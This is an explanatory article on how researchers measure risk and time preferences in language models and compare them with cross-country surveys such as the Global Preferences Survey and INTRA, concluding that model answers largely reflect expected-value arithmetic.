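# Whose risk attitudes language models reflect across countries and cultures

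## What are risk and time preferences, and how are they measured in a language model?

Economists use "risk preference" for how much uncertainty a person accepts for the chance of a larger payoff, and "time preference" for how long a person will wait for one. Both affect almost any decision about money, and both vary between individuals and, on average, between countries. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make such decisions and advise people on them. Suppose a user in Stockholm and another in Cairo each have a year's wages in savings and ask the same assistant whether to move the money into shares. Shares tend to pay more over long periods but can lose a third of their value in a bad year. Facts about markets can't settle how much of that risk is worth taking for the extra return. The assistant's advice therefore depends on an assumption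 about the user's tolerance for risk, which is high if the advice is "move most of it," low if it is "leave it in the bank," and in between if it is "half and half."

The assistant could ask each user about their attitude first, but Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that someone who delegates decisions to a model cannot state her preferences in advance for every choice it will face. For the choices she hasn't covered, the model uses its default attitude, which is the risk or time preference it shows when nobody tells it whose preference to use.

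### Risk

Economists often measure risk preference with gambles, because a gamble reduces the decision to a few numbers. For example, a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 50, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A researcher can offer a person a sure sum instead of the toss and raise it until she finds the two equally good. That sum is her certainty equivalent. She is risk-averse if it is below 50, risk-neutral if it is 50, and risk-seeking if it is above 50. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Someone with a certainty equivalent of 40 has a risk premium of 10, which is the amount she would give up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty.

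A certainty equivalent belongs to one gamble only. To carry an attitude over from one gamble to the next, researchers usually fit a formula for utility, meaning how much a payoff is worth to the chooser. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, who compare models with survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, use the constant relative risk aversion formula:

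U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x is the payoff and r is the risk coefficient. A chooser who follows the formula takes the option with the highest average utility, which may not be the one with the highest average payoff. At r = 0 the formula becomes U(x) = x, so the certainty equivalent of the coin toss is its expected value, 50. At r = 0.5 it becomes U(x) = 2√x. The prize of 100 then gives 20 units of utility and winning nothing gives 0, so the toss averages 10. A sure payment of 25 also gives 10 units, because 2√25 = 10, so the certainty equivalent is 25, half the toss's expected value.

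| Risk coefficient r | Certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of 100 | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71 | −21 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 44 |

The scale is steep, so a difference of 0.25 between two populations is large. At r = 1, a logarithm replaces the formula. When r is 1 or higher, the utility of receiving nothing is minus infinity, so the chooser would refuse any gamble that might pay zero, however large the prize. The Sydney gambles in Song and colleagues' data avoid this problem because their worst prize is 0.5.

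The word "relative" in the formula's name means that only the proportions between payoffs matter. If every payoff is multiplied by 100, the certainty equivalent also grows a hundredfold. Respondents in Hong Kong saw the Sydney gambles with every amount multiplied by 100, and a person who followed the formula would have answered both lists identically. Real people don't quite follow it. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) cites the economists Holt and Laury, who found that relative risk aversion rose with the stakes when the payoffs were real.

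Mikaelson and colleagues don't fit r to language models because, in their view, existing research doesn't support one stable utility formula across models. They instead report certainty equivalents and premiums, which need no formula. They also raise a problem that applies equally to people. Someone who takes a small sure sum over a chance at a large one may dislike risk or may have little use for a large amount of money, and the formula combines both motives in r.

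Loss aversion is a separate attitude, in which a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, test for it by fixing a 50% chance of losing $25 and asking for the smallest win that would make the bet acceptable. An answer of $25 shows no loss aversion, while $50 means that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. Answers to their second loss question, with $100 at stake, are hard to interpret because the wording in their appendix describes both branches as losses.

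### Time

Patience is the willingness to give up a reward now for a larger one later. The standard way to put numbers on it uses two of them. The discount factor δ is the weight a person puts on a reward for each year of delay, so that with δ = 0.95 a reward loses 5% of its value per year. Present bias, β, is an extra one-time markdown on everything that is not immediate. Erdem and Ashok take the model from the economist David Laibson:

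U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the utility received today, u₁ in a year, and so on. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, a payment of 100 a year from now is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76 today. Delay it by a second year and it is still worth about 72. Nearly all of the damage comes from the payment not being immediate. This person takes 80 today over 100 next year. Ask her to choose between 80 in ten years and 100 in eleven, though, and she waits, because the markdown β now falls on both sides and cancels. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. With β = 1 the reversal disappears.

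To calculate β and δ, Erdem and Ashok ask what payment X in one year, and what payment Y in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The first answer gives 100 = βδX and the second gives 100 = βδ¹⁰Y. Dividing one equation by the other gives δ = (X/Y)^(1/9), and then β = 100/(δX). The person in the example would answer about $132 for X and $209 for Y.

The calculation uses dollar amounts in place of utility, which is correct only for a risk-neutral person. For someone with r = 0.5 and a true δ of 0.95, it would give a δ of about 0.90, making her look less patient than she is. Comparisons of patience between populations that differ in risk aversion have the same problem unless the researchers correct for it.

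### Getting an answer out of a model

Most of the methods come from experiments on people. The main one is a list of choices between a sure sum and a gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues tell a model that it is playing a choice game and offer it either a fixed number of tokens or a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The fixed number ranges from 5 to 15, and they offer each amount 50 times. They then fit a curve to the share of sure choices at each amount, and the amount at which the curve crosses 50% is the certainty equivalent. They use tokens, which have no exchange value, to avoid some of the influence of human writing about money. In the standard version, they present each amount as a separate decision and don't mention the others, so that the model can't judge an amount against the range.

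On this grid, a model that always takes the higher expected value, and takes the sure sum when the two are equal, switches between 9 and 10 tokens and so scores 9.5. A score slightly under 10 therefore doesn't indicate caution.

Some lists have no sure option. Song and colleagues reuse answers from taxi drivers in Dhaka, who chose ten times between a narrow gamble (8 or 6) and a wide one (20 or 1), with the chance of the better prize in each rising from 10% to 100%. A risk-neutral person switches to the wide gamble at the third question, where its expected value (6.7) first exceeds that of the narrow one (6.6). Switching later means more risk aversion.

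Erdem and Ashok use a shorter method, asking for the most a model would pay to play a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $100. The answer is the model's certainty equivalent, and an amount below the expected value of $60 indicates risk aversion. They also ask how much it would pay to avoid a 60% chance of losing $80. The expected loss is $48, so a risk-averse model would pay more than that, as people do when they buy insurance.

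Risk preferences can also be measured by self-rating. The Global Preferences Survey, which covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries, asks respondents to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and also to make a series of choices between gambles and sure payments. Self-ratings are crude, since one person's 7 may be another's 5 and nothing depends on the answer. Their advantage for language models is that the question can't be answered by calculation. When a gamble is stated in numbers, a model can compute its expected value, so an answer that exactly matches that value may reflect arithmetic rather than an attitude to risk.

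One reply from a model is weak evidence because models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Near zero, the model almost always produces its most likely reply, and higher values make the replies more varied. Researchers therefore repeat the question, but they don't agree on how often to ask it or how to combine the replies. Song and colleagues ask three times and keep the majority answer. Erdem and Ashok run 100 sessions, each without memory of the others, and keep the median, which hides any split among the replies.

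Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments of this kind and found the same lack of agreement on temperature, answer format and how to handle refusals. Only four of the twelve reported how often a model failed to give a valid answer. This matters for research on caution, because a refusal to answer may be related to a refusal to gamble. In their own tests on four models, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made no difference to how consistent the choices were. But replacing a free numerical answer with a menu of 21 options significantly shifted the average decision in 55% of the cases they tested, which came mostly from games about sharing money, plus one game about risk. A gap between two studies may therefore come from the form of the question rather than from the models.

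Researchers can also read the probability of each answer directly from a model, which they can't do with human subjects. Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), a model assigns a score to every possible next token, and those scores determine the probabilities. Buchanan and Foster describe two investment portfolios by expected return and spread, make the model reply with the single letter A or B, and read the scores for the two letters. At a temperature of 1, if A scores one point higher than B, the model picks A about 73% of the time. One reading therefore gives the strength of the preference, which would take many sampled replies to estimate.

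The scores also reflect irrelevant factors, mainly a bias toward whichever option comes first. Buchanan and Foster correct for this by showing every pair twice with the labels swapped. Suppose portfolio A leads by 3 points, and after the swap the other portfolio, now labeled A, leads by 1. Half the difference, 1 point, is the preference for the original portfolio, and the remaining 2 points come from the label or its position. The method requires access to the model's internals, so for closed models such as GPT-4o they mostly had to use repeated sampling instead. The model also answers with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to a model that writes out a page of reasoning before it chooses.

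### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Whose risk attitude does a model have?" can mean at least three things, and people often cite studies of one as if they were about another.

A model's risk preferences can mean the choices it makes when no country is named, as in the token game and the price questions above. Researchers can compare these choices with those of real populations and look for the closest match, as Erdem and Ashok do with the International Test on Risk Attitudes (INTRA), a survey in 53 countries. People often suspect that the closest match will be a WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) population. Behavioural scientists coined the acronym to criticise their own field for drawing a large share of its subjects from such places and then generalising to everyone. A match shows only that the model's choices resemble a population's,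 and those choices can't be wrong about a country because nobody asked the model to answer for one.

A country persona is an instruction to answer as a described person from a named country. It turns the model's reply into a prediction, which can be wrong. Song and colleagues give the model a respondent's age, gender, education, income, city and country and compare its choices with what the respondents chose. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* does this on a far larger scale, with simulated counterparts of about 70,000 people from the Global Preferences Survey. However, the wording of a persona can bias the results. Song and colleagues' prompt tells the simulated respondent to pay particular attention to differences in expected value, which nudges very different personas towards the same calculation.

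The Stockholm and Cairo savers also raise the question of how a model treats a user whose country it knows. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models decide for a user whether to accept money for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They varied the offer from $1 to $25 and the user's country across 193 countries, and kept everything else the same. The offer at which a model switches from no to yes is the price it puts on that user's hour. This price is related to patience as defined above, but it also depends on what the user could earn in the hour. The researchers compare the prices with national income and with a survey measure of patience, but treat neither as the correct answer. Local wages may justify some of the difference between two users' prices, and the rest may be unfair to one of them.

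A model that does well on one of these questions may not do well on the others. It could be risk-neutral when choosing for itself, predict the choices of Cairo savers well when told to play one, and still give a real user in Cairo the same advice it would give one in Stockholm. Changing the model's role can change its answer even when the prompt names no country. Mikaelson and colleagues ran their token game with the model choosing for itself and then on behalf of a human. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for the human. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a certainty equivalent of 9.50 both times.

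## How much do countries differ in risk-taking and patience?

To judge whether a model answers like a Swede or misjudges Egyptians, we need to know how Swedes and Egyptians answer. For a long time economists had few comparable figures, because most international studies recruited students or other people who were easy to reach. The Global Preferences Survey (GPS), which the polling company Gallup conducted in 2012, measured risk-taking and patience in representative national samples. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) published the results. The survey covered 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population, and the median country had 1,000 respondents.

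### How the survey turns answers into a score

The risk part of the GPS begins with five choices between a sure payment and a draw, and each answer determines the next offer. In the euro version, the draw is always a 50% chance of 300 euros, and the first sure payment is 160. A respondent who takes the payment gets an offer of 80 next, and one who prefers the draw gets an offer of 240. The steps then shrink, and the five answers place the respondent's certainty equivalent on a scale of 32 levels, most of them 10 euros apart. A risk-neutral person, whose certainty equivalent is 150, takes the 160, refuses 80, 120 and 140, and finds the last offer of 150 exactly as good as the draw. She ends at level 15 or 16, in the middle of the scale.

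The patience part works the same way. The respondent chooses between 100 euros today and 154 in twelve months, and the later payment then moves up or down, staying between 103 and 215. Every question compares today with a date one year away, so researchers can't use the answers to separate the discount factor δ from present bias β. Someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95 gives the same answers as someone with no present bias and a δ of 0.76.

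Respondents also answer a question paired with each chain by rating themselves from 0 to 10. The risk question is "In general, how willing are you to take risks?" The patience question is how willing they are to give up something now to benefit more later.

None of the choices involved real money. To find questions that would still predict behaviour with money at stake, Falk and colleagues had 409 German undergraduates make choices for real money in a laboratory, then gave the same students a long list of candidate survey questions. According to their online appendix, they kept the questions that together best predicted the paid choices and took the weights from the same experiment. The chain of choices makes up 47% of the risk score and the self-rating 53%. For patience, the chain of choices makes up 71% and the self-rating 29%.

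To get the final score, the researchers convert each answer to standard deviations from the world average, combine the two answers with the weights, and rescale the result so that all respondents together have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A country with a risk score of 0.3 is therefore, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the world average. The score has no natural unit and doesn't give a certainty equivalent or a risk coefficient r for the country.

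Gallup tried to make the questions mean the same thing in every country. The amounts of money were set in proportion to each country's median household income, and translators put every question into the local language and then back into the original. In trial interviews in 22 countries, some Muslim respondents were uncomfortable with the word "lottery," so the researchers changed it to "draw." Respondents in countries with a history of high inflation said they would always take the money now, so the researchers added an instruction to assume that prices would stay the same.

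### Where people take risks and where they wait

Regional averages in the GPS, in standard deviations from the average respondent worldwide, are as follows:

| Region | Countries | Risk-taking | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 9 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| United States, Canada, Australia | 3 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
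| South and East Asia | 13 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Western Europe | 11 | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East, most of them south of the Sahara. The most cautious countries are not as clearly grouped by region, since Western Europe, Eastern Europe and Asia have almost the same average risk tolerance.

The pattern is clearer for patience. The ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. Our World in Data's *Which are the most patient countries in the world?* lists Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States at the top, and Nicaragua, Rwanda and Georgia at the bottom. Asia's average is zero, but China, Japan and South Korea are more patient than their neighbours.

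The WEIRD label from the previous section therefore covers two rather different attitudes to risk. Americans, Canadians and Australians are about as willing to take risks as people in the Middle East, while Western Europeans are cautious. So a model can't match "the West" as a whole on risk. Western countries do have similar levels of patience, which are far from those in the rest of the world.

### How much a country tells you about a person

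Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 pairs of countries and found a statistically significant difference in risk-taking in 78% of them and in patience in 83%. With a thousand respondents per country, a difference between two countries can be statistically significant even if it is small compared with the differences between people in the same country.

Differences between countries account for 9.0% of the variation among individuals in risk-taking and 13.5% in patience. The rest is variation among people who live in the same country.

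Suppose one person comes from a country at the sub-Saharan average for risk-taking and another from a country at the Western European average, which is 0.45 lower. If scores within each country follow a bell curve with the typical spread, the person from the sub-Saharan country is the more risk-tolerant in about 63% of such pairs, compared with 50% if the two averages were equal. For patience, the widest gap in the table is between the three English-speaking countries and Latin America. In pairs drawn from those two groups, the person from the more patient group is the more patient of the two about 76% of the time.

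The same numbers limit what an assistant can learn from a user's location. An assistant that knows a user's country and that country's true average can reduce its typical error in guessing her risk score by about 5% compared with using the world average, and in guessing her patience score by about 7%. The saver in Cairo and the saver in Stockholm may easily differ in the opposite direction from their countries' averages.

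Gender, age and self-rated skill at mathematics together explain about as much of the variation in risk-taking as country does. Adding them to country raises the explained share to 17%. Women score about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men, and they score lower in 95% of countries. Age makes a larger difference, with fitted risk-taking falling by about 0.4 standard deviations between the ages of 20 and 60. That is nearly as large as the gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. Since African populations are much younger, part of this regional gap must be due to age.

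### How solid is the share?

Some of the variation within countries is noise. People misunderstand questions, tire, or answer differently on another day, and the resulting variation looks like differences in taste. Answers at the top of the risk chain give an idea of how often this happens. To reach the highest two levels, a respondent has to turn down a sure payment equal to the draw's top prize, which someone who wants money and understands the offer has no reason to do. In Vietnam, 118 of 1,000 respondents turned it down.

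Falk and colleagues correct for noise by dividing the between-country share by the reliability of the measure, meaning the part of the variation in scores that isn't error. Earlier research found that people's answers to questions of this kind correlate at about 0.6 when they are asked twice. Dividing by 0.6 raises the between-country share to 15% for risk-taking and about 22% for patience. Even with a very pessimistic reliability of 0.33, the shares are 27% and 41%. Countries would matter more than individuals for risk-taking only if error accounted for over four-fifths of the variation in scores, so the main conclusion looks safe.

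But this correction only handles errors that differ from person to person. Anything that shifts a whole country's answers in one direction is still counted as a real national difference, and several problems in the data could have this effect. In Iran, all the amounts were ten times too large, and the researchers could not correct this. In Vietnam, 676 of 1,000 respondents chose money today over 85% more in a year. The next question then mistakenly offered them less than they had just refused, so they all had to receive the same score. The sample for the United Arab Emirates covers only Arabs, who are less than half of the adults there.

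A more general worry is that the interview method varied by country. Gallup interviewed people by telephone in 18 countries and at home in the others. The telephone countries are all rich except Iran and China. They include Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States, while people in Nicaragua, Rwanda and Georgia were interviewed at home. If people sound more patient on the phone, some of the measured gap in patience between rich and poor countries comes from the interview method. There's no evidence of this effect, but the design can't exclude it.

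The between-country share also depends on the type of question. In an earlier version of *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) report it separately for the two patience questions. It is 15.7% for the choices between payments and only 7.3% for the self-rating. One explanation is that people rate themselves against those around them. A Swede and a Nicaraguan who are each about as patient as their compatriots may both give themselves a 5, which hides any difference between the countries. In that case the choices are the better measure. Another explanation is that the choices pick up something besides patience. A respondent who has lived through a currency collapse may take the money now, even when told to assume stable prices, because he doesn't trust a payment that is a year away. In that case the self-rating may be more accurate. Both explanations could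 be true, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

### Student surveys and paid experiments

Marc Oliver Rieger, Mei Wang and Thorsten Hens ran the International Test on Risk Attitudes (INTRA), the 53-country survey with which Erdem and Ashok compare language models. Its respondents were students, whom Falk and colleagues describe as economics students. A model that matches INTRA's results for Germany therefore matches young Germans with some training in the kind of calculation people might use to answer the questions.

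Its questions, which Erdem and Ashok later put to the models, ask the respondent to name a price or a later payment herself. Unlike the GPS chains, these open questions cover losses, and they can separate β from δ because they use two delays, one year and ten years. But naming a price is harder than choosing between two offers, and a careless respondent can write down anything.

There is little reason to expect the country rankings from INTRA and the GPS to agree closely. INTRA's use of students removes most of the age differences between countries, and with them some of the gap between Africa, where populations are young, and Europe, where they are older. Students resemble their generation where half of all young people go to university, but come largely from its better-off and better-schooled part where only one in twenty does. In the GPS, people who rate their mathematical skill higher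 are more patient and more willing to take risks in almost every country, so students in a poor country are likely to differ more from their compatriots than students in a rich one. The measures differ too, since self-rating makes up more than half of a GPS risk score but plays no part in INTRA's stated prices for gambles.

Paid experiments measure what people do with real money rather than what they say they would do, but they usually share the problem of student samples. In the largest set relevant to the GPS, Ferdinand Vieider and colleagues ran experiments with students in 30 countries. Falk and colleagues cite this work in defence of the self-rating question, because across the student samples the ratings predicted how much risk people took with real money. This evidence helps because cultures may differ in how they use a rating scale, but it doesn't cover non-students such as farmers,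 pensioners and shopkeepers, who make up most of a representative sample.

### Rich people, rich countries

*The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of newer work by several of the GPS researchers, reports that within a country, people with higher incomes are more willing to take risks, but average willingness is often lower in more developed countries.

Richer people can take more risk than poorer people within each country even if people in poor countries take more risk on average than people in rich ones. For example, the poorer half of a poor country might score 0.2 on risk-taking and the richer half 0.4, while the poorer and richer halves of a rich country score −0.2 and 0. The richer half takes more risk in each country, but even the poorer half of the poor country takes more risk than the richer half of the rich one.

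The reasons for the reversal are unclear. Age explains part of it, since poorer countries have younger populations. The link between national income and risk-taking is also weak. Eastern Europe is poorer than Western Europe but just as cautious, while the United States, Canada and Australia are rich and fairly bold. Patience shows no such reversal, since both richer people and richer countries are more patient. In the GPS, patience correlates much more strongly with national income than trust does, though trust is the trait economists had mostly studied in connection with growth.

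Because of this reversal, a language model that infers caution from poverty, as a financial adviser might with an individual client, will predict fairly well which of two people in Lagos is more cautious, but will do badly when comparing Nigeria with Germany.

### Do the datasets agree?

Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, compare the main international datasets. They find broadly similar patterns across the world, with some systematic differences that depend on how each survey measures the preference. They also combine existing sources, including the GPS and the World Values Survey (a long-running international survey of beliefs and attitudes), into a new dataset called Synthetic World Aggregate Preferences (SWAP), which covers 116 countries, 40 more than the GPS.

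The comparison yields six patterns that hold across cultures and survey methods. The most important for judging models is that country rankings are stable across datasets with representative samples. Others repeat the GPS findings that women are on average less patient and less willing to take risks in most countries, that willingness to take risks declines with age, and that patient countries tend to be richer, better educated and more democratic. Two populations also tend to differ more in both preferences the longer ago they shared a common ancestor. The researchers read this as a sign that people pass on such attitudes through culture over very long periods. If so, national averages would change slowly, and a survey from 2012 wouldn't yet be out of date.

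*The Cultural Geography of Choice* goes too far in saying that the stable rankings show national differences are genuine and not a product of survey design. Two surveys can also agree because both make the same mistake, and a telephone effect or a national habit of giving high ratings could appear in each of them. The agreement also depends on the questions. When Falk and colleagues compared country rankings in the GPS with those from a World Values Survey question about adventure and taking risks, the correlation was 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings. For patience, the nearest World Values Survey question asks whether children should learn thrift, and its correlation with the GPS was 0.09, which is close to zero. An older index of "long-term orientation," which the psychologist Geert Hofstede built mainly from the answers of IBM employees, had a higher correlation of 0.44, but it rates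 Eastern Europe and Asia as considerably more patient than the GPS does.

Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2025) tested whether survey answers predict what people do. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, they repeated the German validation exercise with almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many GPS questions correlated with paid choices, but the correlations varied in strength and were sometimes small. The best predictor of people's choices in a paid experiment was their choices in the same experiment with imaginary money. Self-ratings were also among the best single questions in almost every country. However, the ratings and the paid choices seemed to measure different aspects of a preference, and the researchers doubt that one can simply replace the other.

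This complicates the GPS score, which combines a self-rating with a set of choices using fixed weights. The weights were derived from 409 German undergraduates and applied to every country. If the two parts measure different things, a country whose people call themselves cautious but make risky choices would move up or down the ranking if the weights changed.

GPS scores predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Patient respondents are more likely to save and have more education, while risk-tolerant ones are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. These links go in the same direction in almost all countries, which couldn't happen if the measure were mostly noise outside Germany. They support the ranking of people within each country, but they are much weaker evidence about whether Kenya's average is higher than Germany's. Researchers make that kind of comparison when they ask which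 country a model resembles. The best evidence for comparing countries is the correlation between a country's average risk-taking and its entrepreneurial activity, which could have many other causes.

### Using the surveys to judge a model

The surveys are accurate enough to show when a model gets the large regional differences wrong. If a model portrays Nicaraguans as more patient than Swedes, it is almost certainly mistaken, because the gap is too large for any plausible error in the data to explain. Differences in risk-taking are smaller relative to the possible error, and countries near the middle of the ranking can hardly be told apart. If the 76 country averages follow a bell curve, neighbours in the middle are about 0.01 standard deviations apart, while the sampling error of a single average is about 0.03. Dozens of countries could therefore swap places if Gallup repeated the survey.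 If a model's answers fall in this middle range, which country they match most closely is nearly a matter of chance.

The model also has to answer the same questions as the people surveyed. A GPS score combines choices with self-ratings, so a model's certainty equivalent from a token game isn't directly comparable to a national average. It's safer to compare the choices and the self-ratings separately, because they behave differently even among people.

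When a model plays individual respondents, its answers should correlate with their scores more strongly than national averages do. Those averages alone have a correlation of 0.30 with individuals' risk scores and 0.37 with their patience scores (the square roots of the between-country shares of variance). If a simulation that also receives each person's age, gender and income does no better, the extra details haven't helped. Measurement error limits how high the correlation can go. If the scores have a reliability of 0.6, even perfect knowledge of a person's true attitude would give a correlation of only about 0.77.

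## Which country's answers does a model resemble when no country is named?

By 2023, researchers had found that models' values and attitudes resembled those of people in rich Western countries, particularly Americans. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 replies to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. The match also tended to be weaker for countries more culturally distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries.

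In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it, then averaged the similarity across all the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

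Both results describe models that companies have since replaced, but the Western lean on moral questions seems to have persisted. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's civic and moral judgments with European and worldwide survey data and found that they still matched WEIRD countries best.

Even in 2023, GPT's answers could be closer to those of the United States than to any other country's and still be far from them. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to a small number of underlying dimensions, GPT fell among the WEIRD countries on the two most important dimensions and outside the human populations on the next two. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

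### Fourteen questions about money

Erdem and Ashok asked the same question about financial decisions and got a very different result, with the models answering most like students in Tanzania. They took 14 questions from INTRA, a survey of students in 53 countries, and put them to seven models: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1 from China. Three questions are about waiting for money, one is about unknown odds, eight ask for the price of a gamble, and two are about loss aversion. In each of the 100 sessions, a model was told that there were no right or wrong answers and that no calculation was needed, then answered all 14 questions in order.

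Erdem and Ashok represented each model and each country as a list of 14 numbers, the median answers to the 14 questions. They compared the lists in two ways. One was hierarchical clustering, which starts with each list as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, producing a tree of nested groups. Their preferred version defines the distance between two lists as 1 minus their correlation, so lists that rise and fall together are close.

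They also used principal component analysis, which compresses the 14 answers into a few composite scores that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Three scores preserved 79% of it. The first, which preserved the most, depends mainly on the eight gamble prices. They then sorted the models and countries into three groups on this basis. One group held the models and Tanzania, another held only Georgia, and the third held the remaining 40 countries.

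The models formed their own cluster in both analyses, with Tanzania as the only country beside them. Erdem and Ashok say that the models' answers differ substantially from those of most nations, and that statistical closeness may not mean cultural similarity. The models' separation from most countries is a more reliable finding than their match with Tanzania, and their answers explain it.

### Is it a preference or arithmetic?

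The paper's summary table gives the medians for the eight gamble questions. Its overall medians pool the 53 countries with the seven models, so the typical country's price would be slightly lower than the last column shows.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median of the models | Median of countries and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $10 | $91 | $91 | $25 |
| 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $60 | $13.70 |
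| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $90 | $27.50 |
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $10 | $3.30 |
| 60% chance of $400 | $240 | $240 | $25 |
| 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $100 |
| To avoid a 60% chance of losing $80 | $48 | $48 | $25 |
| To avoid a 60% chance of losing $100 | $60 | $60 | $34.20 |

The models' column matches the expected values. Seven models each have a median answer for eight gambles, and the averages and ranges in the table imply that 52 of these 56 medians equal the expected value exactly. The other four are $10 instead of $91, $59 instead of $60, $5,750 instead of $6,000, and $160 instead of $240.

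No population behaves like this. *Risk Preferences Around the World*, the INTRA team's paper on the gamble questions, reports that students in all 53 countries were on average risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. In the table, people offer far less than $60 for a 60% chance of $100. They also offer less than $48 to avoid an expected loss of $48, which means they would rather gamble than pay that amount. Under the constant relative risk aversion formula, a price of $13.70 for a 60% chance of $100 gives an r of about 0.74, compared with 0 for the models.

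Part of this gap reflects how much money people have rather than their attitudes to risk. The questions ask for the most a person is willing to pay for a gamble, and few students in any country have $6,000 to spend on one. Models have no such limit, which may be one reason why people's prices rise only about sevenfold when the prize grows from $100 to $10,000, while the models' prices rise a hundredfold.

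The gamble questions alone can't show whether the model prefers risk neutrality or is only multiplying payoffs by their probabilities. The questions about time help distinguish the two because they have no expected value to compute.

The models' median answer for how much money in ten years would replace $100 now is $259, which is $100 compounded at 10% a year (100 × 1.1¹⁰ = 259.37). The highest answer, $310, is almost exactly what 12% gives. The models seem to have picked an interest rate and applied the compound interest formula. But for a delay of one year, the median answer is $105, a rate of 5%, and none of the seven models gave an answer above $110. If one model gave both median answers, its implied rate would be 5% for the first year and about 10.5% a year for the next nine.

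The remaining time question offers a choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Waiting earns 11.8% in one month, so anyone who would wait a year for an extra 10% should take the $3,800. At least two of the seven models usually took the $3,400, a choice that reflects neither good arithmetic nor a consistent preference.

The question about unknown odds is the only gamble that doesn't give all the probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 70 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions, and the model wins $100 if it bets on the colour that is drawn. With no information about the split, the natural guess is 35 yellow balls, which makes yellow a better bet than red on average. But people tend to choose red because they know its odds, a habit economists call ambiguity aversion. All seven models gave the same answer as most countries. Erdem and Ashok don't say how they coded that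 answer, but it is very probably red. If so, the models gave up some expected value to avoid unknown odds.

Most of the apparent risk neutrality therefore probably comes from arithmetic, since the questions contain everything needed for a calculation. This doesn't matter if a user tells an assistant to buy any gamble that seems worth its price and the odds are known, because a model that computes averages will still act as a risk-neutral buyer. But a saver who asks whether to move a year's wages into shares has not supplied any probabilities, so these eight answers are a poor guide to what a model will tell her.

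### Discount factors that can't be right

Erdem and Ashok also report that four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) have a discount factor δ above 1, which means valuing money more the later it arrives. Erdem and Ashok take this as a sign that the models don't reason coherently about time.

The paper's own table rules out a δ above 1. Since δ = (X/Y)^(1/9), it can exceed 1 only if a model's answer for payment after one year (X) is larger than its answer for payment after ten (Y). The models' medians run from $100 to $110 for X and from $150 to $310 for Y, so any pair of them gives a δ between about 0.88 and 0.97.

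The reported δ may be the median of values calculated separately for each session. A median above 1 would then require a model to ask for less money after ten years than after one in at least half of its sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the table. An inverted fraction wouldn't explain the result either, because it would put all seven models above 1, not just four. The claim should be set aside until someone recalculates δ from the raw answers.

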